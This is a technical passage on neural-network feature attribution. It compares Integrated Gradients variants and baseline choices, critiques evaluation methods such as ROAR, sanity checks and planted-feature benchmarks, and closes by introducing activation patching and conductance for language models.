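Here E is the average over random baselines x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. Each draw picks one baseline and one position, so it needs only one gradient. Averaging the completeness equation over baselines gives

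EG₁(x) + … + EGₙ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

Expected Gradients averages IG results over the baselines, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baselines. For x₁x₂² at (2, 3), with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as equally likely baselines, IG gives (6, 12) for the first baseline and (4.33, 12.67) for the second. Expected Gradients gives their average, (5.17, 12.33). These scores total 17.5, which is the output of 18 minus the average baseline output of 0.5.

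Erion and colleagues say that the method removes the need to choose a baseline, as IG requires. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the analyst must now choose a distribution of baselines instead. In a linear model, the method also gives zero attribution to features at their average value, because the comparisons with higher and lower baselines cancel.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, argue that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, found that it brought little benefit on images. On ResNet-50, Expected Gradients placed 50% of its positive attribution on the object in ImageNet photographs, compared with 52% for ordinary IG. On ViT-B/16, the shares were 44% and 47%.

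On three tabular datasets, small changes to the input shifted Expected Gradients scores two to six times as much as they shifted IG scores. Random sampling may explain part of this, because two runs of Expected Gradients on the same input also differ when few samples are drawn.

### Realistic and coarse-to-fine paths

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, the most direct fix is to keep the path among realistic images. Enhanced IG and Manifold IG do this by tracing the path through a generative model's internal representation instead of pixel values.

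*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares Enhanced IG and Manifold IG with ordinary IG on ImageNet. Its main metric, DiffID, is the model's confidence as pixels are restored in order of attribution, minus its confidence as they are removed in the same order. On ResNet18, Enhanced IG scored 0.150, Manifold IG 0.160 and ordinary IG 0.159. Either the generative model was too poor to help, or unfamiliar inputs are not the main reason for IG's low score.

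Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced in 2020, starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. It integrates the derivatives along this path, so it is complete relative to the blurred copy.

The path depends only on the image, so linearity and the dummy axiom still hold. Symmetry preservation does not, because two interchangeable pixels with the same starting and final values may have different neighbours and so change at different points along it. A pixel can also brighten and then darken, so non-decreasing positivity is no longer guaranteed.

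Spectral IG also adds coarse structure first, but chooses it differently. For each colour channel, it subtracts the baseline from the image and treats the result as a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and ranks them by strength. The path fades in the strongest patterns first:

γ(α) = x′ + Σ φₖ(α) × (pattern k)

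where φₖ rises from 0 to 1. In the recommended setting, the strongest pattern fades in between α = 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the very weakest between 0.6 and 1. As with Blur IG, the method integrates the derivatives along its path.

Spectral IG keeps linearity, the dummy axiom, and completeness relative to the original baseline. Kim and colleagues also prove that if flipping or rotating images never changes the model's output, then flipping or rotating the input and baseline transforms the attribution map in the same way. This symmetry property is different from the 2017 symmetry axiom.

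Spectral IG can give credit to a pixel that equals its baseline. For example, a four-pixel image might have three white pixels and a black one in the bottom right corner, with a black baseline. The strongest pattern includes some brightness in that corner, which the second pattern later removes. The black pixel rises to about 0.41 and returns to 0, and its contributions on the way up and down may not cancel. But such a path can violate non-decreasing positivity, and the pixel's score partly reflects brightness that is in neither the image nor the baseline.

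Kim and colleagues tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18. Higher DiffID scores are better:

| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

They conclude that Spectral IG depends least on the baseline, which the table supports. But the table also shows that the choice of baseline accounts for much of its lead over IG. With a zero image, which the paper's main comparison uses for IG, Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as IG. With a blurred copy, the gap is only 0.01. With the average colour, Guided IG does best.

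Spectral IG is also sensitive to how much the patterns overlap as they fade in. On photographs of pets, raising the overlap setting from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered its score from 0.518 to 0.363, below IG's 0.379. Kim and colleagues suggest that the path had become too similar to a straight line, but that should cause a gradual decline. On text, the recommended setting did worse than IG in three of four tests, probably because strong patterns in a matrix of word embeddings need not match coarse meaning.

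### Paths that depend on the model

Guided IG starts at the baseline. At every step, it computes the gradient and moves only the features with the smallest absolute derivatives, such as the lowest tenth, towards their final values, to avoid collecting large derivatives from irrelevant pixels. *Guided Integrated Gradients* includes an example with a photograph of a flower pot, in which the Guided IG map has less noise outside the pot than the IG map.

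As a path method, it keeps completeness, but like other methods with adaptive paths it loses linearity. We can see this with the model x₁x₂², baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 3), using a simple version that moves one feature at a time, starting with the one that has the smaller derivative. The derivatives at the baseline are 1 and 2, so x₁ moves first and gains 1, and then x₂ gains 16. If we add 3x₁ to the model, the derivatives at the baseline become 4 and 2, so x₂ moves first. It gains only 8, half its earlier score, even though the added term doesn't involve x₂, and x₁ then gains 12.

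In Kim and colleagues' tests, Guided IG beat IG on ImageNet with all three networks but did worse on pet photographs with two of the three.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the model to determine both the baseline and the path. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method starts at the input and moves in small steps towards that prediction along the shortest route in the Fisher–Rao geometry, which is designed for probabilities. The square roots of a prediction's probabilities give a point on a sphere, and the route follows the arc between the points for the two predictions. For two classes, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28).

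At each step, the algorithm changes the image to move the model's prediction toward the next point on the arc, while penalties discourage speckled changes. FRInGe then integrates the gradient of the class's logit along this sequence of images. The scores are complete only relative to the last image reached, whose prediction may not be uniform. Like Guided IG, FRInGe does not satisfy linearity.

A uniform prediction can also come from an image that contains information. An attacker could alter a photograph to make the model's prediction uniform, as in the earlier microscope example. The penalties in FRInGe make such images less likely but don't rule them out.

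Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten methods on six ImageNet networks. On a metric that measures whether accumulated attribution grows in step with the model's confidence as pixels are restored, FRInGe had the highest average on five networks. With ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.577 for Blur IG and 0.443 for IG, although the uncertainty ranges of FRInGe and Blur IG overlap. On a simpler metric, how quickly confidence rises, Blur IG scored highest at 0.563, compared with 0.492 for FRInGe and 0.415 for IG.

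### Which part of the path should count

Image classifiers saturate early on the straight path, so most of the IG score comes from near the start of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues see this as the purpose of the method, since the model recognises the object there. Others see the derivatives there as noise and reduce their influence.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw new baselines at random from the line between the original baseline and the input, and average the IG scores. The derivative at position α then counts only for baselines that lie before α. With evenly distributed baselines, this amounts to a weight of α:

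PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

This requires no more gradients than IG. For x₁x₂² at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, it attributes 4.5 to x₁ and 9 to x₂. Their total, 13.5, is the output of 18 minus the average output along the line, 4.5. The method is therefore complete relative to that average rather than to the original baseline. It still satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom.

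It also violates the sensitivity axiom. The earlier function that equals 3x up to 0.5 and 2 − x after that rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Its average along the line is also 1, so its only feature gets a score of zero. Saturation also makes the scores too small. If an output rises steadily until α = 0.2 and then stays flat, they add up to only a tenth of the rise.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that, if the noise in the derivatives is independent at every point of the path, their weighting reduces the variance of the scores to a third. They confirm this on three small functions with artificial noise. But the weighting can also shrink the scores. In a linear model it halves each score and reduces the standard deviation only to 58%, so the noise becomes larger relative to the score. For x₁x₂², whose derivatives grow along the path, the noise becomes relatively smaller. Whether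 the method helps therefore depends on where along the path the output changes.

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, replaces each point on the path with a distribution of inputs. For images, it starts with wide random noise around the average colour and ends with narrow noise around the actual image. For each pixel, it integrates the derivatives of the model's average output with respect to the centre and spread of the pixel's distribution, then adds the two results. The scores sum to the change in this average output along the path. They do not exactly split F(x) among the pixels, because the final average still includes some noise. The method satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom because the distributions do not depend on the model.

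Reveal-IG can give a nonzero score to a feature at its reference value, because it treats learning that the feature is exactly average as information. For F(x) = x² at x = 0, reducing the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 lowers the average output from 1 to 0.0625, so x gets a score of −0.94, while IG with a zero baseline gives 0.

Murphy and Shrestha compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, using an insertion-minus-deletion score. When they ranked pixels by positive attribution only, Reveal-IG scored 0.234, Guided IG 0.104, Blur IG 0.085 and IG 0.076. With absolute attribution, Blur IG scored 0.199 and Reveal-IG 0.196. They also tested how well the summed attribution of a random group of pixels predicted the effect of removing the group. Reveal-IG scored highest at 0.080 and IG scored 0.020, but both scores are low for a measure that is normally a correlation.

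The same tests included Integrated Decision Gradients, which gives extra weight to the parts of the path where the output changes quickly. Nearly all of its attribution comes from the start of the path, while most of Reveal-IG's comes from near the end. Both beat ordinary IG on all four image metrics, which is evidence against treating early derivatives simply as noise.

Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG. On tabular data, it took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG. For tabular data, Reveal-IG changes the probabilities of values observed in the training data, so it also works with decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

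### The authors' own benchmarks

All these numbers come from researchers testing their own methods, often with metrics that resemble the methods being tested. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe for each network on a score that included insertion and deletion. They suggest that Blur IG may lead on those metrics because both the method and the test blur the image. Murphy and Shrestha's image test also used blur, and Blur IG did best on it when they ignored the signs of the attributions. In their tabular tests, methods that replace features did well on metrics that do the same.

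Even if removing pixels is a valid test, a small lead for one path is weak evidence that it describes the model better. A large gap is stronger evidence, but the three-baseline test shows that such a gap can shrink when both paths use another baseline.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

No benchmark can choose the baseline, because different baselines answer different questions. The following procedure makes the choice explicit:

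1. Write down the comparison in words. If a loan applicant asks why she did worse than successful applicants, use successful applicants as baselines. Martino and Tschiatschek cite a similar case from particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.
2. Check what the baseline values mean in their original units. A blood sugar of 0 does not mean that the measurement is missing.
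3. Apply the same preprocessing to the baseline as to the input.
4. Run the model on the baseline and record the output. For a set of baselines, record the average and the spread, since a wide spread means that the scores mix very different comparisons.
5. Look for features close to their baseline values that could still matter. If there are any, add a baseline on the other side, and inspect the results separately before averaging them.
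6. Repeat the analysis with a second reasonable baseline, chosen before seeing any maps, and report which conclusions change.

A straight path is a sensible default because it keeps linearity and makes the comparison easy to state. An analyst who uses another path should explain what it adds for the question being studied.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For IG, readers need to know at least which output is explained, the baseline in original units, how it was preprocessed, the model's output at the baseline, the path, the number of gradients, and how far the sum of the scores is from the difference in output. A lender might write: "The scores explain why this applicant's predicted probability of default is 0.61, compared with an average of 0.08 for 500 customers who repaid. We used straight paths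 and 100 gradients per customer, and the scores add up to within 1% of the difference."

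## Controlled experiments: removed features, planted features and randomised weights

Researchers usually compare baselines and paths by removing pixels and recording how the model's output changes. Sarpong and Commey observe that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. In other experiments, researchers plant a feature in the data so that they know the right answer beforehand, or replace a network's trained weights with random ones to see whether its attribution maps change.

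### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests evaluate attributions without requiring training. A deletion test ranks the pixels of an image by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value such as black or the average colour, and runs the network again. Repeating this with more and more pixels gives a curve of the class score against the share of pixels removed. If the ranking is good, the score should fall early. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise early. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

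The two tests can give different results when features are redundant. In the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at the input (1, 1), deleting either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but inserting either one into a zero input raises the output from 0 to 1.

A more serious problem is that the network has never seen images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining reversed more than four fifths of the drop, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects.

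A deletion score still accurately describes how the model responds to damaged images. It is weaker evidence about which pixels mattered in the undamaged image, because a ranking can score well when the damage itself, rather than the loss of important pixels, changes the network's output.

### Removing pixels and retraining

To separate lost information from unfamiliar images, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

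1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images, and average the result over five such networks.

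A large fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace. As controls, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random and pixels chosen by an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network. They used ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, on Birdsnap's photographs of birds and on Food-101's photographs of dishes. The table gives the accuracy on two of the datasets after removing 90% of the pixels, so a lower number means a better ranking:

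| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The last three rows combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image. Gradients and IG did worse than random removal, and SmoothGrad did worse still. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal. These two methods also worked well with IG scores in place of gradients, reducing accuracy on Birdsnap to 14.93% and 16.43%.

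IG has also done poorly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. In the ROAR test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), pixels were removed in order from IG's highest-ranked down, and retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a similarly weak result and notes that IG performs badly despite satisfying completeness and the sensitivity axiom. These axioms constrain how IG divides the change in output, but they do not imply that the highest-scoring pixels are the hardest to replace.

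Numerical error may have made IG look worse, because Hooker and colleagues used only 25 steps, which is few for an image classifier. But plain gradients, which involve no integral, also did worse than random removal.

### The effect of signs on the ranking

ROAR's handling of signs explains much of the weak result. It ranked pixels by their gradient and IG scores from most positive to most negative, so removing the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative scores, which can matter as much as the positive ones.

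Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels, and the results support this explanation. On Birdsnap, networks reached 57.51% accuracy with the tenth of the pixels that had the highest gradients and 56.08% with the tenth that had the lowest, but only about 38% with a random tenth. For IG, the top and bottom tenths gave 62.64% and 60.30%. Both ends of each ranking thus held much more information about the class than random pixels did, and removing one end left the information at the other.

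When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, gradients and IG became slightly better than random. Squaring a single map ranks pixels only by the size of their scores, and taking absolute values would give the same ranking. The result therefore supports ignoring the sign in this test, but it cannot favour the squared derivative over the absolute one. "IG is worse than random" is also too broad a conclusion, because it holds for the signed ranking but not for the ranking by size.

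The reverse experiment also changes which method looks best. When only the top tenth of pixels was kept, accuracy on Birdsnap was 62.64% with IG's ranking and 55.32% with SmoothGrad-Squared's. On Food-101, it was 82.35% and 73.05%. Hooker and colleagues give this experiment less weight because it separates the methods less clearly than removal does. Still, a method that finds the pixels a classifier needs does not necessarily find the smallest sufficient set.

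### Squaring before averaging

Squaring a single map helped a little, and averaging signed maps did not help. Averaging squared derivatives or measuring their variance produced the large gains. Both methods keep pixels whose derivatives change sign between noisy copies and therefore cancel when SmoothGrad averages them.

Hooker and colleagues found that the average gradient was small compared with the average squared gradient in many images, so VarGrad makes up most of SmoothGrad-Squared. This explains why the two methods scored about the same. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

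These results support removing the sign before averaging, as the older global measures do. They don't show that squares work better than absolute values, because the experiment did not include an average of absolute derivatives.

### Whether retraining tests the model or the data

Retraining replaces the network that the map was meant to explain. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of each X-ray, and the map correctly highlights the tag. If we remove the tag and retrain, the new network can learn to use the lungs instead, so its accuracy may barely fall and the correct map gets a poor score. This is a serious limitation because finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use attributions.

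Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data has the same problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it stayed level until the other twelve features were gone. They take this as evidence for retraining.

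But the formula that generated the data puts the same noise term in all 16 features. A linear model can therefore use the twelve uninformative features to estimate and subtract the noise, so it gives them weight. The original model relied on these features, which partly explains the drop without retraining. The retrained model did not need them because it could cancel most of the noise with the four remaining features.

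Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but defend the test. If accuracy falls, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant, and if they were redundant, accuracy should drop sharply once all copies of the information are removed. Some evidence also suggests that networks with the same architecture learn similar features in different training runs. This defence is reasonable for comparing averages over ordinary photographs, but it doesn't help with the X-ray tag, where retraining pushes the network towards learning something else.

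### Better scores from blurring

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a different objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. If blurring improves the ROAR score, then a map with a better score does not necessarily contain more information about the network.

They prove that this can happen using an example with two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the label equals the first feature. Suppose an attribution method ranks the first feature higher for a random half of the inputs and the second feature higher for the rest. Removing the top-ranked feature then leaves the label recoverable in some cases, and the best retrained classifier is 75% accurate. If every map is replaced with a fixed one that always ranks the first feature higher, accuracy falls to 50%, which is a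 perfect ROAR result even though the fixed map contains no information about any model.

The effect is common in practice. Song and colleagues tested nine kinds of attribution map on three image datasets, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons. Gaussian blurring of the maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of them. Replacing each pixel's attribution with the largest one nearby improved the ROAR score in 74.

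One could reply that a better ROAR score after blurring may reflect a more accurate ranking, because blurring averages out noise. Similarly, averaging ten readings from a poor thermometer adds no information, but the average is a better estimate of the temperature than any single reading.

That reply cannot explain another of their experiments, in which they chose the pixels to remove without using a network. From the bird photographs in the CUB-200 dataset, they removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle. With half the image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a whole missing part, such as the bird's head. Attributions that highlight compact regions therefore score well on this test regardless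 of how the network uses those regions.

Song and colleagues also compared methods without adding blur. A measure of the removed regions' fragmentation explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Part of this relation could be legitimate, because a map that finds the whole object will be both compact and correct. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad remove whole objects, so their strong results do not establish that they describe the network better.

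The shape of the removed area can also bias the score in the other direction. If a map outlines a bird exactly, the retrained network can recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed a variant called ROAD, which fills the removed area with values estimated from neighbouring pixels to make it harder to detect. Song and colleagues found that compact regions still have an advantage under ROAD, where Gaussian blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. They recommend reporting how fragmented the maps are alongside any ROAR score.

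Leakage may also have affected the experiment that kept only a tenth of the pixels, since the positions of the kept pixels could reveal the object's outline. No single removal score is conclusive. Kim and colleagues evaluate Spectral IG with ordinary removal, retraining, a test designed to limit leakage, and a test of whether the map locates the object.

### Comparing the top and bottom of a ranking

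In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) changed ROAR to test the absolute derivative directly. They trained one network on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that kept the same number of lowest-ranked pixels. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that pixels with small derivatives predict the class better than pixels with large ones.

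The results varied with the data and the network. On photographs of house numbers, the score was positive whenever less than 100% of the pixels were kept. On images of clothing, it was no better than a random ranking's. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes, it was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept.

Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs gave positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training gave higher scores. On the house numbers, with a tenth of the pixels kept, the adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than ordinary networks. How well the absolute derivative works therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

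Leakage may also contribute to the negative scores, because keeping only the lowest-ranked pixels can leave a hole in the shape of the object. But it is unlikely to explain the difference between networks on its own, since adversarially trained networks scored well even though their gradients tend to trace objects more clearly, which should make the leak worse.

### Planted features

DiffROAR still depends on retraining, and with natural photographs nobody knows which pixels the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which only one part of each image can determine the class. Each image consists of two square blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines.

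The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, which they could only do by using the digit. Blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the absolute derivatives were large on both the digit and the pattern in ordinary networks, and large only on the digit in adversarially trained ones.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the derivatives highlight places where a digit could have appeared in other images, and called this feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. The derivatives of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

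They found the same behaviour in a simpler dataset with ten features. In each example, one of the first five features equals the label, 1 or −1, and the other nine features are 0. An ordinary network with one hidden layer had equally large derivatives in every example for all five features that could hold the label. They also proved that very wide networks of this kind have an ideal solution whose derivatives are equal across all features that could hold the label and zero for those that never do.

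The model F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, which classifies every example correctly, shows why. If x₃ = 1 and the rest are 0, all five derivatives equal 1, because raising any feature would raise the output by the same amount. The derivatives correctly describe the effect of small changes, and mislead only if we read them as showing which feature produced this output.

IG with a zero baseline gives correct attributions on this dataset for any network. The nine features that equal 0 match the baseline and get zero attribution, so by completeness the active feature receives the whole change in output. Gradient times input also gives those nine features zero attribution.

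This success depends on whether the baseline suits the dataset. The pattern in BlockMNIST contains bright lines, so IG with a black baseline can give it credit if the derivatives there are large along the path. If the planted feature were a dark patch, IG with the same baseline would give it no credit. A planted-feature benchmark therefore tests the combination of method and baseline, and reports of its results should include both.

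Also in 2021, Yona and Greenfeld put two objects in each image and trained different networks to recognise one or the other (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). The maps focused on the object that determined the label. But according to Shah and colleagues, an earlier study by Yang and Kim, which used custom image datasets, found that several attribution methods wrongly highlight irrelevant features more often than plain gradients do.

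The 2024 backdoor benchmark, which trains networks to respond to a planted trigger, is another test of this kind. Benchmarks from 2026, such as Murphy and Shrestha's, more often use ordinary photographs in which people have marked the object. These tests are closer to practical use but provide weaker evidence, because a network may recognise a boat partly from the water. A map that highlights the water would then be faithful to the network but lose points for highlighting an area outside the marked object.

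When we plant a feature, we need to check that the network uses it as intended. High accuracy is strong evidence of this when nothing else predicts the label, as in BlockMNIST. It is harder to generalise from such data to photographs, where many overlapping features support the same answer.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. If a trained network and one with random weights yield the same map, the map can't show what the trained network learned.

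"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of the output layer, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the input, and computed a new map at each stage. For Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. A separate test randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. The paper also used smaller networks on images of digits and clothing.

They compared each new map with the original using the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it once with the signs kept and once with absolute values.

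When the attributions kept their signs, the correlations for gradients, gradient times input and IG on Inception v3 fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a near-zero correlation for IG with an Inception network after randomising only the last layer.

When absolute values were used, the maps from gradient times input and IG still resembled the originals after several stages of randomisation, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Plain gradient maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues count gradients as passing the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, gave nearly the same map even when the whole network was random.

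They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training images. On new images, these networks were no more accurate than chance. The signs in their IG maps differed from those of normally trained networks, but the digits were still easy to recognise. An analyst who looked only at the shape could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

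### Why the image stays visible

With a black baseline, IG multiplies the average derivatives by the image itself, so the image shows through whatever the derivatives are.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). Two linear models have independent random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative. With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero in both models and gives each white pixel a score equal to its weight in that model.

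The expected rank correlation of the two signed maps is zero. If we take absolute values, every white pixel ranks above every black pixel in both maps, and the rank correlation is about 0.98, although the models have nothing in common. If we then compare only the white pixels, the correlation is again about zero.

So the similarity comes from the pixels that match the baseline, which IG must score at zero for every network. This is a good reason not to judge IG maps by eye, particularly when they show absolute values, but it isn't evidence that IG is insensitive to the weights. Shah and colleagues list IG among the methods whose attributions stay the same when the model or the labels are randomised. This overstates the result, since the signed rankings changed almost completely.

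Adebayo and colleagues use linear models to make a similar argument. Their formula for IG on a linear model contains an extra factor of 1/2, which would violate completeness, but a constant factor doesn't affect rank correlations.

Edges can also appear without multiplication by the input. In a network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. This pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter weights are random. An image of edges can look like a convincing explanation because people often expect to find the evidence at an object's edges.

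### Replies to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. In a photograph with one central object, most methods highlight the object, so maps from different networks look alike. When they used images with two objects, the maps from trained networks differed clearly from those from random ones. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer one over the other based on randomisation.

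Even if guided backpropagation passes a test, it still has other problems, such as violating the sensitivity axiom. But a method's failure on one set of images may be partly due to those images.

Binder and colleagues (2023) criticise the order of randomisation. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same features in the image, and units with large values are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original structure. They also point out that maps of pure noise do very well on the test because they have almost no similarity to one another. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking attribution methods.

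Hedström and colleagues later proposed two revisions. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to reduce the effect of random speckle. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing pairs of maps. These changes address the noise problem and the effect of layer order, but a method's maps can still respond to the weights and misrepresent what they do.

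### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | How the trained model responds as ranked pixels disappear or return | Whether the response is due to lost evidence or to an unfamiliar image |
| ROAR | Whether the highest-ranked pixels hold information that the other pixels cannot replace | Whether the original model used that information, or whether a good score only reflects compact regions |
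| DiffROAR | Whether the highest-ranked pixels predict the class better than the lowest-ranked ones | Whether the original and retrained models use the same pixels |
| Planted features | Whether a map marks the feature that determined the output, when only one feature could have | Whether the method works as well on natural data or with another baseline |
| Randomised weights | That a method ignores what the network learned, if the map does not change where it should | That a method is faithful if its map does change, or which of two such methods is better |

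## Tests against interventions inside language models

Activation patching measures how one internal component of a language model affects its output. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the component's value from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. This needs no retraining and gives the exact effect of that change, so researchers can check a gradient-based estimate against it. The copied value is also a better replacement than the pixel values used in deletion tests on photographs, which make the images unfamiliar to the network.

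### Activation patching

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token an embedding. Attention heads and MLPs then add their outputs to a running total for each token. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while MLPs, which are small networks, process each token separately.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". A corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so that Mary and John become about equally likely. The output measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In GPT-2 small, this difference averages 3.80 on the original prompts and 0.03 on the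 corrupted ones.

If copying one head's value from the corrupted run lowers the difference from 3.8 to 2.8, that head's effect is −1. Measuring every component this way takes one run per component and prompt. Many researchers also want to know which connections between components matter, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Gradients can be used to estimate the effects of all these connections at once.

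### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients (IG) to hidden units. They define the conductance of a hidden unit y as

Cond(y) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

where the sum runs over the input features and both derivatives take their values at the point x′ + α(x − x′). As α increases, y itself changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ. Conductance therefore adds up the small changes in y, each multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to y at that moment. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is a path method applied to the hidden layer, which allowed them to compute it with standard gradient code.

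If every path from input to output passes through a layer, the conductances of its units sum to F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule, summing (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) over the layer's units y gives ∂F/∂xᵢ, so the total equals the sum of the IG scores. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the attention heads, so the heads in one layer do not account for the whole change by themselves.

The function F = x₁x₂² can be treated as a small network with a hidden unit h = x₂², so that F = x₁h. As α goes from 0 to 1 on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), h equals 9α² and grows at the rate 18α, while the slope of F with respect to h is x₁ = 2α. The product of these two rates is 36α², which averages 12 over the line, so h has a conductance of 12. The other value in that layer, x₁, passes through unchanged and has a conductance of 6.

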